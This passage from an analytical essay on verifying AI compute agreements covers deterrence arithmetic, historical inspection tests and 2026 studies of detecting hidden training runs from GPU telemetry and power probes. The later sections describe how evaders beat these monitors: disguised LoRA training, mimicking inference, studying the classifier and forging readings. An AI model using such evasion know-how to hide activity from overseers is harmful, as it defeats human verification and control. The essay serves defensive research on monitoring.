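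If the injured country only restores that situation, the violator loses only what the agreement was worth to it. If that is a tenth of *G*, even a 90% chance of detection will not deter a violation. The injured country may also do nothing about some of the violations it detects, in which case the violator keeps its gain from them. The relevant risk is then *q* multiplied by the chance that a detected violation is punished. With *q* at 32% and a threshold of 29%, that chance has to be at least 89%, so letting more than one in nine detected violations go unpunished would undo the benefit of the better schedule.

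### When a violation looks like a malfunction

A government may fail to punish a violation because it can't prove that there was one. Cankaya's proposed system compares digital fingerprints of a data centre's network traffic with later recalculations of the same work. A mismatch may be due to cheating by the operator, a bit flipped by a cosmic ray, or evaluation software that misjudged an unusual case. An evader who expects to be able to blame a malfunction has less to fear from detection. But if the verifier treats every mismatch as deliberate, false accusations will soon destroy the agreement. Cankaya cites the overconfident assessment of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical evidence.

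He proposes testing the system beforehand to learn what false positives typically look like and what causes them. The parties would also agree on a procedure for responding to a mismatch. Disclosure and investigation would increase in steps, and the procedure would reliably end by attributing the mismatch to technical error or malice.

Testing gives the verifier a baseline. If innocent faults produce about 20 mismatches a year, a year with 60 needs explaining. But a single violation might add only one mismatch, which counting wouldn't reveal, so the investigation has to be able to tell a violation from an innocent fault. In the running example, it would have to correctly identify at least eight out of nine real violations, even if punishment always followed. Cankaya does not specify such a procedure, and asks experts what could be borrowed from the verification of chemical, biological and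 nuclear weapons rules. The inspected state would have to accept in advance that an unexplained mismatch leads to more intrusive access, which it will be reluctant to grant.

American regulators certified the diesel cars in the Volkswagen emissions scandal using a laboratory test with a published driving cycle. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University reported on three diesel cars they had tested on the road with portable instruments. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. Both had met the limit in the laboratory. The third car, from another manufacturer, mostly met the limit on the road, so ordinary road conditions could not easily explain the difference.

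For about a year, Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unexpected driving conditions. It recalled cars for a software update, but regulators tested them again and still found excess emissions. The company admitted the truth only when the regulators made clear they would not approve its 2016 diesel models. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that software in about 482,000 cars sold in the United States had turned on full emission controls only when it detected the official test. On the road, emissions were up to 40 times the limit.

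The regulators eventually got an answer because they could repeat the measurements and withhold something the company needed. Parties to a treaty would have to negotiate both powers beforehand. Because the laboratory test was predictable and recognisable, it had almost no chance of detecting this violation, however many cars went through it. The instruments were accurate, and small samples were not a problem, since every car with the same software behaved in much the same way.

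### Randomness, surprise and secrecy

Random selection prevents the evader from knowing where or when a check will come, even if the evader knows the odds. The 32% in the two-site example already accounts for an evader who knows the schedule's probabilities and how good the inspectors are at each site, but not the result of the next draw.

Publishing the odds of inspection can even help the inspector. Von Stengel builds on Maschler's 1966 result about inspector leadership, in which the inspector publicly commits to a randomised schedule. Without this commitment, both sides randomise, and the inspected party sometimes cheats. If the inspector commits, the inspected party complies as long as visits remain, and the inspector does better. This works only if the inspector is bound by the schedule, because the inspected party would have little reason to trust an announcement that the inspector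 could quietly abandon.

Surprise keeps a randomly chosen site from preparing for the inspection. If a month's notice reduced detection at B from 50% to 20%, the best guarantee across the two sites would fall from 32% to 16%, well below the threshold for deterrence. For computer records, an early commitment can serve much the same purpose as surprise, as in the data-centre example and Cankaya's design. Such a commitment doesn't help with physical evidence that someone can move or switch off.

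Inspectors who keep a method secret can catch an evader who has prepared for the wrong check. If an undisclosed measurement raises detection at B from 50% to 80%, the inspectors have an 80% chance of detecting cheating there as long as the measurement stays secret, but they may not know when the evader learns of it. A new draw restores the protection of a random schedule every quarter, while a leaked method may take years to replace. A secret method also does little to deter cheating, because the evader bases its decision on the 50% detection rate it knows about.

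Secrecy is especially hard to keep between rival states. The inspected state will want to know what any foreign device in its data centre does, if only to make sure it isn't spying. Cankaya expects both sides to check that the sensors guarding against data leaks behave as specified. He also wants open attempts to break the system before anyone relies on it. A verifier should therefore assume in its worst case that the evader knows the method. If the mechanism deters only while the method stays secret, one leak defeats it, possibly without the verifier noticing.

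### Doping at the 2011 athletics world championships

Athletes know when the big competitions are, and they can choose what to take and when to stop. At the 2011 world championships in Daegu, South Korea, 0.5% of biological tests were positive, according to the University of Tübingen's *Doping study* (2017). Tests around a competition often come too late to find a drug that an athlete took long before, according to the university's statement.

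In *Doping in Two Elite Athletics Competitions Assessed by Randomized-Response Surveys*, Ulrich, Pope and colleagues (2018) surveyed the athletes to estimate how much doping the tests had missed. Each athlete thought of someone whose date of birth they knew. If that person was born on the 1st to the 10th of a month, the athlete answered a harmless question, whether the birthday fell in the first half of the year. Otherwise, the athlete answered whether they had knowingly broken the anti-doping rules by using a prohibited substance or method in the past 12 months. The researchers saw only a "yes" or "no" and could not tell which question the athlete had answered.

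They could still estimate the total. About a third of the athletes should get the birthday question, and half of those should answer yes. If π is the share who doped, then

share answering yes ≈ 1/3 × 1/2 + 2/3 × π

If 46% answer yes, π is about 44%. The published estimate for the world championships was 43.6%, with a 95% confidence interval of 39.4% to 47.9%. For the Pan-Arab Games in Qatar later that year, the estimate was 57.1%.

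The interval accounts for chance variation in the sample, but not for athletes who ignored the instructions or birthdays that don't follow the expected pattern. Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden figures*, consider both serious problems. Petróczi also co-wrote the 2018 paper. In countries where many births go unrecorded, officials often enter 1 January as the date of birth. An athlete who thinks of such a person gets the harmless question and answers yes, which makes doping look more common. Athletes could also avoid the doping question by choosing a convenient birthday. Random answers would pull the estimate towards 50%.

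The same athletes in Daegu took a second survey, which gave them five statements, four about birthdays and one about doping, and asked only how many were true. From these answers, Petróczi and colleagues estimate that 21.2% had doped, with an interval of 9.7% to 32.7%. They also estimate that 32% of respondents had not followed the instructions. By a rough calculation with the formula above, birthdays recorded as 1 January could explain the whole gap between 21.2% and 43.6% only if about 22% of the athletes had thought of someone with that date, and the actual share is unknown.

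Ulrich, Cléret and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Prevalence of Doping Among Elite Athletes*, reply that the second survey is the unreliable one. At the Pan-Arab Games, it put dietary supplement use at 8.6%, while the first method gave about 70%, in line with earlier research on elite athletes. They suggest that respondents lost count because they had to add up the true statements in their heads. Allowing for undercounting, they get a doping rate of at least 36.7% in Daegu from the same answers. They also point to the 2018 paper's conclusion that at least 30% had doped, which was based on checks of how mistaken or dishonest answers might have affected the result.

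The supplement figure is a strong reason to distrust the low estimate, but it doesn't show that the high one is right, because the birthday problem remains. Blood samples from athletes at the same championships offer some independent evidence. *Prevalence Estimate of Blood Doping in Elite Track and Field Athletes* (Faiss, Saugy and colleagues, 2020) used them to estimate that 18% of endurance competitors had engaged in blood doping, with an interval of 14% to 22%. Petróczi and colleagues see this as support for their lower figure, but the 18% estimate leaves out every other form of doping, and the organisers had announced the blood tests beforehand.

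The gap between surveys and tests also appears outside Daegu. In *Doping Prevalence in Sport from Indirect Estimation Models*, Sagoe, Cruyff and colleagues (2026) pooled results from 34 studies that used surveys of this general type. They estimate that 14.1% of competitive athletes in multi-sport samples had doped in the past year, while only about 1% of laboratory tests find a prohibited substance. Several critics of the 2018 estimate worked on this analysis. Many of the athletes competed below world level. In the studies that measured compliance, an average of 29% of respondents had not followed the instructions, so the pooled figure is also uncertain.

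Even the lower end of the critics' interval for Daegu, 9.7%, is about 19 times the share of positive tests. The comparison is imperfect because the survey covered a whole year and a test may cover only days. But a clean test at the championships is very weak evidence that an athlete did not dope during the year. If we start from the critics' estimate of 21.2% and treat each test as one athlete, a negative result lowers the probability that the athlete doped only to about 20.8%.

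## How to test a mechanism against an adversary who adapts

The surveys in Daegu gave some idea of what the doping tests had missed, but only after the championships were over. A verifier wants to know the worst-case detection probability before it relies on a mechanism. For most mechanisms, the practical way to estimate that probability is to have capable people try to beat the mechanism.

Machine-learning researchers apply a version of this rule to software that must withstand inputs meant to fool it. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a 2019 guide to testing defences against such inputs, Carlini and colleagues argued that the attackers in a test must know how the defence works and design their attacks around it. Researchers have since broken many defences that had done well in their developers' own tests.

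### Defining the violation and the evader

A test needs a written statement of the violation that matters, including its size and how soon the mechanism has to find it. For the data centre, this could be one undeclared training run above the threshold, found before the run ends. For AI, the size that matters is still unsettled. Cankaya asks readers how large a covert effort would have to be to matter, and whether defeating a slowdown would take several hidden runs.

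A weak test measures something easier than how many violations the mechanism catches, such as overall accuracy. If one record in 1,000 is false, a detector that passes every record is 99.9% accurate but misses every false one. A reader can learn more from the number of violations in the test and the number the mechanism found.

The testers also have to state the evader's access, knowledge, budget and aim. At the data centre, the evader runs the hardware and writes the records. The testers might give it the detector's full documentation, a working copy to practise on, and six months. It wants a usable model without getting caught, so a trick that ruins the training run doesn't count as a success. Cankaya assumes a stronger adversary, a government with the world's most advanced cyber capabilities that colludes with all its domestic companies. He calls his account of the threat under-developed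 and asks security experts to improve it.

Many weak tests use an evader who was unfamiliar with the detector. Signs of this include attacks that predate the detector, random disturbances used as attacks, or a report that omits what information the attackers had. Giving the evader only an afternoon to work weakens a test in much the same way.

Another shortcut is to test one component alone. A detector may recognise training very well in a laboratory, but in the data centre it also depends on correct wiring, guards, and people who follow up its alarms. Cankaya expects that an attacker facing a correctly installed system may turn instead to the supply chain, the construction work or the physical replacement of parts. A test of the software does not cover those routes. It measures only *r* in the earlier formula, so *c* and *s* are still guesses. Readers can recognise this shortcut when a claim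 about "the system" rests on tests of one part.

### Attacking, repairing and attacking again

An independent team should then attack the version the verifier intends to use. If the developer pays the team and hopes for a pass, the team can please its client by stopping early. Paying for each successful evasion removes that incentive, although someone then has to check that each one achieves the stated aim. Evaluators should report who chose the attackers, who paid them, and how long they worked. Otherwise, readers can't rule out that the team had a reason to let the mechanism pass.

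After the developers repair the weaknesses, the team attacks again with full knowledge of the repairs. The earlier results no longer apply, because a repair can open a new weakness or move the old one. If a report says that the developers fixed every problem the attackers found but describes no later attack, its figures describe the unrepaired version, which nobody will use.

No number of failed attacks proves that the next one will fail, but it helps to know how the results changed with effort. Suppose the lowest detection rate that attackers had achieved was 60% after a week, 40% after a month and 25% after three months, when the money ran out. A fourth month might well have lowered it further. If the rate had stayed at 25% through another six months of attacks, we could trust that figure more.

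Repeated repairs can also leave a mechanism that catches only the strategies its developers have seen. The testers therefore need held-out strategies, which they keep from the developers and use only in the final test. These should differ in kind from the known ones. A test is weak if it only holds out some examples of the same few strategies, so a reader can check whether the report counts strategies or only examples. Once the developers have repaired the mechanism against a held-out strategy, the testers need a new one.

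Keeping strategies secret is difficult when the test must run on the developer's own machines. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a meeting on verifying AI development, Koen van der Veen of OpenMined discussed ways to audit an AI model without the auditors revealing their tests or the developer handing over the model.

Even good held-out strategies are not a random sample, because nobody can draw at random from every possible evasion. If ten random draws had all failed, the 95% upper bound on the share of strategies that succeed would be 26%, but ten failed held-out strategies don't support that bound. Even a small share would matter, because an evader needs only one strategy that works.

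### What the report of a test should contain

Suppose a test of a workload detector at the data centre gives these invented results. The developers knew about strategies A, B and C when they repaired the detector, and the testers held back D and E.

| Strategy | Caught by first version | Caught by repaired version | Extra computation for the evader |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 37 of 40 | 36 of 40 | None |
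| B | 28 of 40 | 35 of 40 | 10% |
| C | 8 of 40 | 34 of 40 | 20% |
| D (held out) | Not tested | 30 of 40 | 50% |
| E (held out) | Not tested | 10 of 40 | 40% |

The repaired detector catches 87.5% of the jobs that use strategies its developers knew, and 72.5% of all the jobs. An evader would choose strategy E, which the detector catches 25% of the time, so 25% is the number to report. A reader who finds only an average should ask for the results for each strategy.

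With only 40 jobs, the 95% confidence interval for E runs from about 13% to 41%. That range includes the 29% risk that was enough to deter the evader in the earlier example, so this test is too small to show whether E would be worth trying. The lowest of several results may also be low partly by chance, so the testers should run E again on fresh jobs.

Whether evasion is worthwhile also depends on its cost to the evader. At a 25% risk, the evader in that example expects to gain an eighth of the value of success. If the extra computation for E costs more than that, the evader will comply even though the detector usually misses E. A report that lists successful evasions without their costs can make a useful mechanism look worthless.

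Suppose also that the repairs raised the false alarm rate from 2% to 5%. With 1,000 compliant records each quarter, the inspectors would have to clear about 50 false alarms instead of 20. The detection rate and the false alarm rate need to come from the same version at the same setting. A report could mislead by taking its detection rate from a strict setting and its false alarm rate from a lenient one.

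The result also needs an expiry date and a list of changes that would invalidate it sooner, such as new chips, a software update or a leak of the attackers' methods. Attackers' tools improve even if the mechanism stays the same. *AViD Workshop 2026* mentions Anthropic's report that its Mythos model had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system. A test by people without such a tool may be weak evidence about an evader who has one. It is a warning sign if a mechanism's owner calls it "validated" without giving a version or a date.

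### Planted violations and blind inspectors

Testing people is harder than testing software because people get tired, talk to one another, and try harder when they know someone is watching. Testers can measure how well inspectors perform by inserting known violations among ordinary cases and counting how many the inspectors find. If inspectors find six of ten planted false records, their detection rate is 60%, but with only ten planted records the 95% confidence interval is about 26% to 88%.

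The inspectors have to be blind, meaning they don't know which cases are violations. Ideally they also don't know how many violations there are or that a test is under way. The escorts should be blind as well, because an escort who knows the answer can give it away by accident. The test must include compliant cases, because otherwise an inspector who flagged everything would score 100%.

Two weaknesses are harder to spot. The planted violations may be cruder than anything an adaptive evader would produce, so testers should report who made them and whether those people tried to fool the inspectors. Violations may also be far more common in the test than in real life. Inspectors are likely to stay alert when they expect a violation every few cases, but they may not after seeing 1,000 honest records in a row.

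Under a treaty, planting a test violation at a foreign site would require the operator's help, and the operator would learn what the inspectors miss. A government can avoid this by testing its inspectors at its own facilities first.

### Fake nuclear weapons in 1967

The United States did this when it was considering destroying nuclear weapons jointly with the Soviet Union. It had offered to transfer 60,000 kg of weapons-grade uranium-235 to peaceful uses if the Soviet Union transferred 40,000 kg, with both sides taking the material from destroyed weapons. The trial, Field Test FT-34, was the culmination of Project Cloud Gap. According to FAS's *Project CLOUD GAP*, the Department of Defense and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency ran the project to find out whether possible disarmament measures were technically feasible.

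The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Demonstrated Destruction of Nuclear Weapons* (1969), the declassified final report, describes the design. Between June and October 1967, 26 inspectors with some background in nuclear weapons or chemistry worked at four American weapons plants. They examined batches that contained 40 real weapons and 32 fakes in total, without knowing which were which. They had to call an object real unless they could give a reason for calling it fake. The organisers varied how much the inspectors could see, and specialists counted the classified facts that each level of access exposed:

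| What the inspectors could use | Fakes called fake | Real weapons called fake | All verdicts correct | Classified items exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside view, size and weight | 3% | 15% | 48% | 34 |
| Also open access doors and Geiger counters | 40% | 10% | 68% | 41 |
| Also photographs and better radiation instruments | 53% | 8% | 75% | 60 |
| Also X-ray images | 62% | 5% | 80% | 112 |

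The counts of classified items cover the whole exercise and include some duplicates.

At the lowest level of access, the inspectors would have done better to call every item real, which would have made them right 56% of the time. Their verdict of "real" was no evidence that an item was real, since they gave it to 97% of the fakes and 85% of the real weapons. With X-rays, they gave it to 38% of the fakes and 95% of the real weapons, so the verdict divided the odds of a fake by 2.5, which is still modest.

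An evader could probably have done better than the 62% suggests. The testers used four types of fake, and expected inspectors to recognise three of them as access increased but the fourth to pass even with X-rays. Inspectors could have averaged 62% without ever catching the fourth type, which is the one an evader would have used.

A later paper exercise gave little sign that more expertise would have helped. Five teams from weapons laboratories judged the same objects from written information and caught 58% of the fakes at the X-ray level. They judged every object correctly when they had information from complete access to the dismantling. But the experts who rated the value of the exposed secrets gave complete access an average score of 445, pulled up by a few extremely high ratings, compared with 97 for X-ray access. The agency concluded that inspectors would need complete access to be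 reasonably certain.

The test also covered laboratory analysis of the uranium and plutonium from the weapons. Plant staff tampered with 187 sample operations, and the inspectors detected seven, or about 4%. Most detections followed equipment faults or mistakes by laboratory staff, who got better at evasion as the test went on. The final team of three professional scientists detected none of the 12 evasions it faced. With so few trials, a true detection rate of up to 22% is still plausible.

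The agency called 4% a substantial risk for the evader. An evader who had to tamper with 20 samples, each with an independent 3.7% risk of detection, would have a 53% chance of being caught at least once. That probably overstates the risk to someone who had rehearsed, because the evaders could have corrected many of the mistakes that gave them away. The agency considered the evasions relatively unsophisticated.

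Most of the tampering with uranium samples exaggerated the uranium-235 content by about 2%, and specialists thought that 5% was achievable. A 5% exaggeration in a declared Soviet transfer of 40,000 kg would have left the transfer about 1,900 kg short, which is 76 times the IAEA's current significant quantity. The inspectors' weight records were no safeguard either. For one batch they were off by 800 pounds, about 3% of the batch's weight but equal to 93% of the fissile material recovered from a batch.

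FT-34 did not test whether the inspectors would have recognised a sham plant. They also had to judge whether the plants were genuine, and they were convinced, but all the plants were genuine.

The exercise took about 43 person-years of work. Staff at the Atomic Energy Commission, which owned the plants, had doubted its value beforehand, according to the commission's internal memorandum *Project Cloud Gap* (1967). The results seem to justify the effort, since they showed that the least intrusive inspection, which best protected secrets, was almost useless for finding fakes. The agency still recommended another full test before any agreement, using the actual facilities, procedures and types of weapon, because FT-34 had shown that planners could not anticipate every problem.

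### Undercover tests at American airports

A more recent test, at US airport checkpoints, covered people and equipment together. In 2015, undercover testers from the Department of Homeland Security tried to carry mock explosives and banned weapons past Transportation Security Administration (TSA) screeners. *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, 2015) reported that the testers succeeded in 67 of 70 attempts. CNN's *TSA screeners failed tests to detect explosives, weapons* (2015) reported that officials confirmed the figure, although the department had not yet finished its own report.

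Three detections in 70 attempts is a detection rate of about 4%. If the attempts were independent, the 95% interval runs from about 1% to 12%, so the rate is low even allowing for chance. The public figures don't include a false alarm rate.

Accounts of the design differ. Fishel and colleagues described "red teams" that tried to beat the system at dozens of airports. But John Roth, the department's Inspector General, told Congress that the testers were auditors without special knowledge or training, working at eight airports. Roth's account is more direct, and it makes the result look worse for the TSA, because a trained evader would presumably do at least as well as an untrained auditor.

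In that testimony, *TSA*, Roth (2015) said that his office had deliberately tested the checkpoint as a whole. It found failures in the technology, the procedures and the screeners' work, and the results were consistent across the airports. A laboratory test of a scanner would have missed much of this. Roth also described the value of repeating a test. In 2014, his auditors found that checked baggage screening had not improved since their 2009 report, despite more than $550 million of investment.

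The TSA also tests its own screeners. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reported in 2016 that one of the agency's two covert testing programmes had produced unreliable results, with pass rates that were probably too high. Tests by an independent contractor had exposed the problem. It may not have affected all of the TSA's internal testing. Defense Daily reported Roth as saying that the agency's own covert tests had given results very similar to his, though he may have been referring to the other programme.

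A pass rate is of limited use in deciding what to fix if nobody knows why screeners failed. In 2008, GAO found that the TSA office running national covert tests did not systematically record the causes of failures or the practices at airports that did better.

Further rounds of testing did not settle whether the checkpoints had improved. Roth (2016), in *Frustrated Travelers*, counted eight covert audits of passenger and baggage screening since 2004. His office found deficiencies again in 2017, and Smith (2017), in *‘Disturbing’ TSA failures laid bare in undercover test*, reported that members of Congress were alarmed but that the results remained confidential. GAO auditors watched 26 of the TSA's covert tests for *Aviation Security* (2019). One of their recommendations, listed by HSToday, was to examine what might affect the covertness and consistency of tests run by airport-based officials.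 If screeners recognise a tester, they know they are being tested, and the pass rate is weak evidence of how they perform on an ordinary day.

### How much of a test to publish

The airport tests raise the question of who should see the results. The TSA keeps the rates and the specific weaknesses secret, and Roth accepted that this was justified. But his office (DHS OIG) argued in a statement about its reporting policy that effective oversight depends on detailed, public reports.

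Making a design public lets more people look for faults in it. Cankaya published his design as a working draft so that experts could point out its errors before anyone builds it. At the AViD workshop, Quintus Kilbourn of Flashbots outlined ways to develop open-source hardware that outsiders could more easily inspect for vulnerabilities.

But an evader reads the same reports. A published design makes it easier to build a replica for rehearsals, and a published evasion saves the evader the work of discovering it. Repairing the fault it exploits may take days if the fault is in software, but could take years if it is in hardware at hundreds of data centres.

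Separating the design from its unrepaired weaknesses resolves part of the dispute. A state that hosts the equipment will probably learn the design anyway, so letting outsiders examine it adds little risk. A weakness that still allows evasion is much more worth keeping secret.

Daley wants testers to disclose their funding, in addition to the agreed threat models and independent replication mentioned earlier. He also proposes a similar division of what they publish. Some of the work could be public. For sensitive assessments, a panel that has security clearance or is trusted by both sides would keep the methods secret but release its conclusions and uncertainty ranges. In the airport case, the public instead got conflicting accounts of the design and a leaked success rate with no uncertainty range.

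Replication can also help estimate how many weaknesses both teams missed. Suppose one team finds six weaknesses, another finds five, and three are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's six, so its five may be about half of all the weaknesses. That suggests ten in total, of which the teams have found eight. The estimate assumes that the teams worked independently and that every weakness was equally easy to find. In practice, some are much harder to find, so the true number is probably higher. A panel could publish these counts without describing any methods.

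If the worst-case detection rate is too low to deter an evader, publishing it shows the evader that cheating is worthwhile. A panel could allow time for repairs before it publishes. But it shouldn't publish only the good results, because governments would soon learn to assume that any unpublished result was a failure. The panel would do better to commit to a publication date before the test begins.

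Daley admits that none of this will work if the parties don't trust the panel, its handling of their secrets, or its account of the results. He cites as a precedent the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later went into the verification system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. He thinks AI needs much shorter cycles, perhaps beginning with separate national or unofficial exercises. That starting point seems realistic, since each government could attack its own equipment without showing a rival anything.

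### A checklist for readers

If a test report leaves any of these questions unanswered, the detection rate it gives is at best an upper limit on what the mechanism would achieve against an adaptive evader.

- What violation did the testers look for, how large was it, and how quickly did the mechanism have to find it?
- Did the attackers know how the mechanism worked, and did they have a copy to practise on and a realistic budget?
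- Who paid the attackers, and did anyone involved benefit from a pass?
- Did they attack the whole system, including the people who operate it and follow up its alarms?
- Did they attack again after the last repair, using strategies that the developers had never seen?
- What was the worst result, from how many trials, and what did that evasion cost?
- What was the false alarm rate for the same version at the same setting?
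- If people carried out the inspection, did they face planted violations without knowing which cases were false?
- Which version did the team test, and what date or change makes the result expire?

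## What adversarial tests of AI workload monitoring have found

The agreement in the running example restricts training but not inference, so an operator could hide a large training run by recording it as inference. To catch this, inspectors must distinguish training from inference without reading the job itself. Their success rate is *r* in the earlier calculations. In 2026, several researchers measured this rate on real chips while trying to fool their own detectors.

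### How training differs from inference

When a model answers a question, data passes forward through it once. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each of the model's internal values should change, and an update step, which changes them. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training on a given amount of text needs roughly three times the computation and energy of running the model on it. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) treats this as a physical limit on evasion, because nobody can do the same training with only the energy used to run the model.

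Heavy chip use isn't enough for a verifier to identify training, because inference can look much like training in a snapshot. On one type of chip, Rahman and Tajdari compared how much computation different jobs did for each unit of data they moved. Of 286 setups that involved no training, 101 fell within the range typical of training.

Patterns over time separate the two much better. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found that the update step is the most distinctive part of training. They expect memory speed to limit this step, so it draws less power than the rest of the cycle and produces its own pattern of frequencies. When several chips train one model together, they also exchange data in characteristic ways.

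### Five rounds of monitor against evader

Rahman and Tajdari used readings already provided by NVIDIA's graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips behind most AI work. Once a second, they recorded nine measurements, including power draw, temperature and memory use. They collected 1,404 runs on nine GPU models: 867 training runs (421 of them disguised), 352 inference runs, and 185 runs of other work such as scientific computing.

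With these recordings they trained a classifier, software that learns from labelled examples to sort new ones. It was correct about 98.2% of the time, with a false alarm rate of 3.06%. The test included disguised training, but the classifier had already learned from other runs that used the same disguises, so 98.2% is a fair estimate only for an evader who uses a disguise the developers have seen before.

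The researchers also played five rounds in which the evader introduced new strategies and the defender retrained the classifier. They ended with 20 families of strategies. The ranges below cover the strategies in each round:

| Round | New class of evasion | Caught before retraining | Caught after retraining on it | Caught when held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Manipulating utilisation | 6–96% | 100% | 59–100% |
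| 2 | Reducing memory use, mimicking other work | 20–95% | 100% | 80–100% |
| 3 | Training disguised as inference | 48–57% | 100% | 87–100% |
| 4 | Combined methods on one GPU | 83–100% | 100% | 98–100% |
| 4 | Methods using several GPUs | 71–100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | Evaders who had studied the classifier | 6–100% | 100% | 43–87% |

For the last column, the defender trained on other strategies and left out the one under test.

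Across the 18 families from the first four rounds, held-out detection averages 95.2%. Adding the two families from evaders who had studied the classifier lowers the average to 92.2%. The classifier caught nine of the 20 families every time, but an evader would choose from the five it caught less than 90% of the time, whose detection rates were 87%, 87%, 80%, 59% and 43%. The hardest to detect used a disguised form of LoRA, an efficient training method that changes only a small fraction of a model's values.

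Even the held-out figures may be somewhat too high. Rahman and Tajdari left each strategy out of the training data, but the strategies still influenced the classifier's design. After rounds 3 and 5, they gave it new measurements in response to strategies that had just succeeded. They also acted as both evader and inspector, so an outside team might have found a more effective evasion strategy.

### How much the evader knew

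Rahman and Tajdari call their fifth round "a disaster scenario for governance" and compare it to a developer infiltrating the regulator and stealing the classifier. A post titled *Whitebox evasion is the baseline for GPU workload* argues that such access would be normal between two states that distrust each other, because both would insist on inspecting the detector. For a treaty, that makes 43% a better planning figure than 92%.

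But even 43% may overstate how often the classifier would catch an evader. The evaders in round 5 had studied the classifier from round 4, and their best strategy got past that version 94% of the time. The 43% is for the repaired classifier, which evaders never got to study because there was no sixth round. A state with a copy of the classifier currently in use is in much the same position as the round 5 evaders whose strategy was detected only 6% of the time. Rahman and Tajdari want further rounds to find out whether classifiers become more resistant in general, or whether an evader with access to one can always beat it.

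In the earlier deterrence example, an evader complied if its risk of being caught was above 29%. A detection rate of 43% would therefore deter it, but 6% would not. At 6%, a clean result lowers a prior of 10% to only about 9.5%, even if the check covers every chip.

*Whitebox evasion is the baseline for GPU workload* suggests publishing the detector but keeping the measurement schedule secret and changing it regularly. This would stop an evader from behaving well only during measurements, but it wouldn't help against a disguise that works no matter when measurements are taken.

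The results for multiple GPUs are more encouraging. When a disguise strategy was held out of the training data, the classifier still caught at least 99.6% of the training disguised with it, on machines with up to eight GPUs. A run large enough to cross a treaty threshold would need far more than eight chips, so these cases may be closer to the one a government cares about. However, none of the four multi-GPU strategies came from an evader who had studied the classifier, so nobody knows whether the detection rate would hold in a test like round 5.

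### Readings that the operator could forge

All these rates depend on the readings being genuine. That is a reasonable assumption if the evader is a customer renting chips from a cloud company, because the company controls the machines. Under a treaty, the inspected party owns the machines and controls the software that reports the readings. If that party can falsify the readings, the probability of detection may fall to almost zero, however good the classifier is.

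Rahman and Tajdari list what a working system would need. The monitor must read the chip through a path that the operator can't tamper with, the chip must sign the data before sending it, and the verifier must be able to confirm that the monitoring software is the agreed version. The study leaves open how to provide these protections in hardware. NVIDIA sells a protected mode called Confidential Computing, but *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) notes that advanced physical attacks are explicitly outside the mode's scope. A government hiding a training run in its own data centre would have the access and money to carry out such attacks.

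A verifier has to discount the detection rate by the chance that the operator can forge readings unnoticed. If that chance is one in five, the 43% rate falls to about 34%.

The study is also limited to NVIDIA chips released since 2020, and its evaders used only a standard programming framework, whereas a state could write its own low-level software. Its ordinary workloads omit much of what real data centres do, such as answering many users at once, which affects the false alarm rate as much as the detection rate.

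In a side experiment, Rahman and Tajdari also measured power at the wall socket for 49 workloads on a desktop computer. Everything apart from the GPU drew about 68 to 80 watts during ordinary jobs, but 180 to 230 watts with some of the disguises. The GPU's own readings do not show this increase, so measurements from outside the chip can add useful information.

### A power probe outside the chip

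Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200, so that the measurement would not depend on the operator. They made five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 non-AI workloads. On 930 recordings of undisguised work, their detector separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including for models that were not in its training data.

They then tried to disguise training as inference in four ways and made another 680 recordings. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals:

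| Strategy | Detector trained only on undisguised work | Detector also trained on the other three strategies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 74–92% | 100% |
| 3 | 80–100% | 99–100% |
| 4 | 30–74% | 48–88% |
| 4, with an added rule | 90–100% | 98–100% |

The fourth strategy is also a disguised form of LoRA. To catch it, Gargiulo and Kulp added a rule that checks for the brief trace of the update step. Detection rose to at least 98%, but they designed the rule after seeing this strategy defeat their detector. The increase shows that a defender can repair this weakness. The 48–88% result is more relevant to a strategy the defender has not seen.

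The rule also added false alarms when the researchers set its threshold on one part of their recordings and tested it on the rest. It added none when they used all the recordings, but that does not show that the rule avoids false alarms, because they had chosen the threshold so that it would not flag any of the undisguised inference or non-AI recordings.

These results do not establish that the probe works better than the chip's own readings. Gargiulo and Kulp say that their probe's higher speed seems to make evasion substantially harder, but they mistakenly give 98.2% as the earlier study's average with strategies held out. That figure is its overall accuracy, and the held-out average was 92.2%. On the hardest strategy, the probe's interval of 48–88% lies above the earlier study's 43%, but the two studies used different evaders, chips and models, and the evader behind the 43% had studied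 a previous version of the classifier.

A detector built from one chip may also work badly on another. When Rahman and Tajdari trained a classifier on a single consumer GPU, its accuracy on data-centre GPUs often fell below 50%. When they trained it on eight GPU models and tested it on the ninth, its accuracy on undisguised work was at least 99.4%. So the probe's detector probably needs recordings from many more chips. Collecting them would be slow but not obviously difficult.

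The inspected state may object that a fast probe reveals too much, since other researchers have used similar physical signals to recover the design of AI models and the text that users typed. But Gargiulo and Kulp found that their detector still reached about 95% accuracy on undisguised work with 1/256 as many measurements per second. The two sides could perhaps agree on a slower probe that can still detect training but reveals less about other work, though researchers would first have to repeat the evasion tests at the lower speed.

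Gargiulo and Kulp also found that the evasion strategies cut training speed by 28% to 69% on the four models for which they report it. The fourth strategy cut it by 34% to 69%, so training that would take three months without evasion would take about four and a half to ten months. LoRA also limits what the training can change, which makes it less useful to an evader who wants a wholly new model. These drawbacks would deter a company that has to compete, but *Whitebox evasion is the baseline for GPU workload* points out that they may not deter someone who can wait and whose motives aren't economic.

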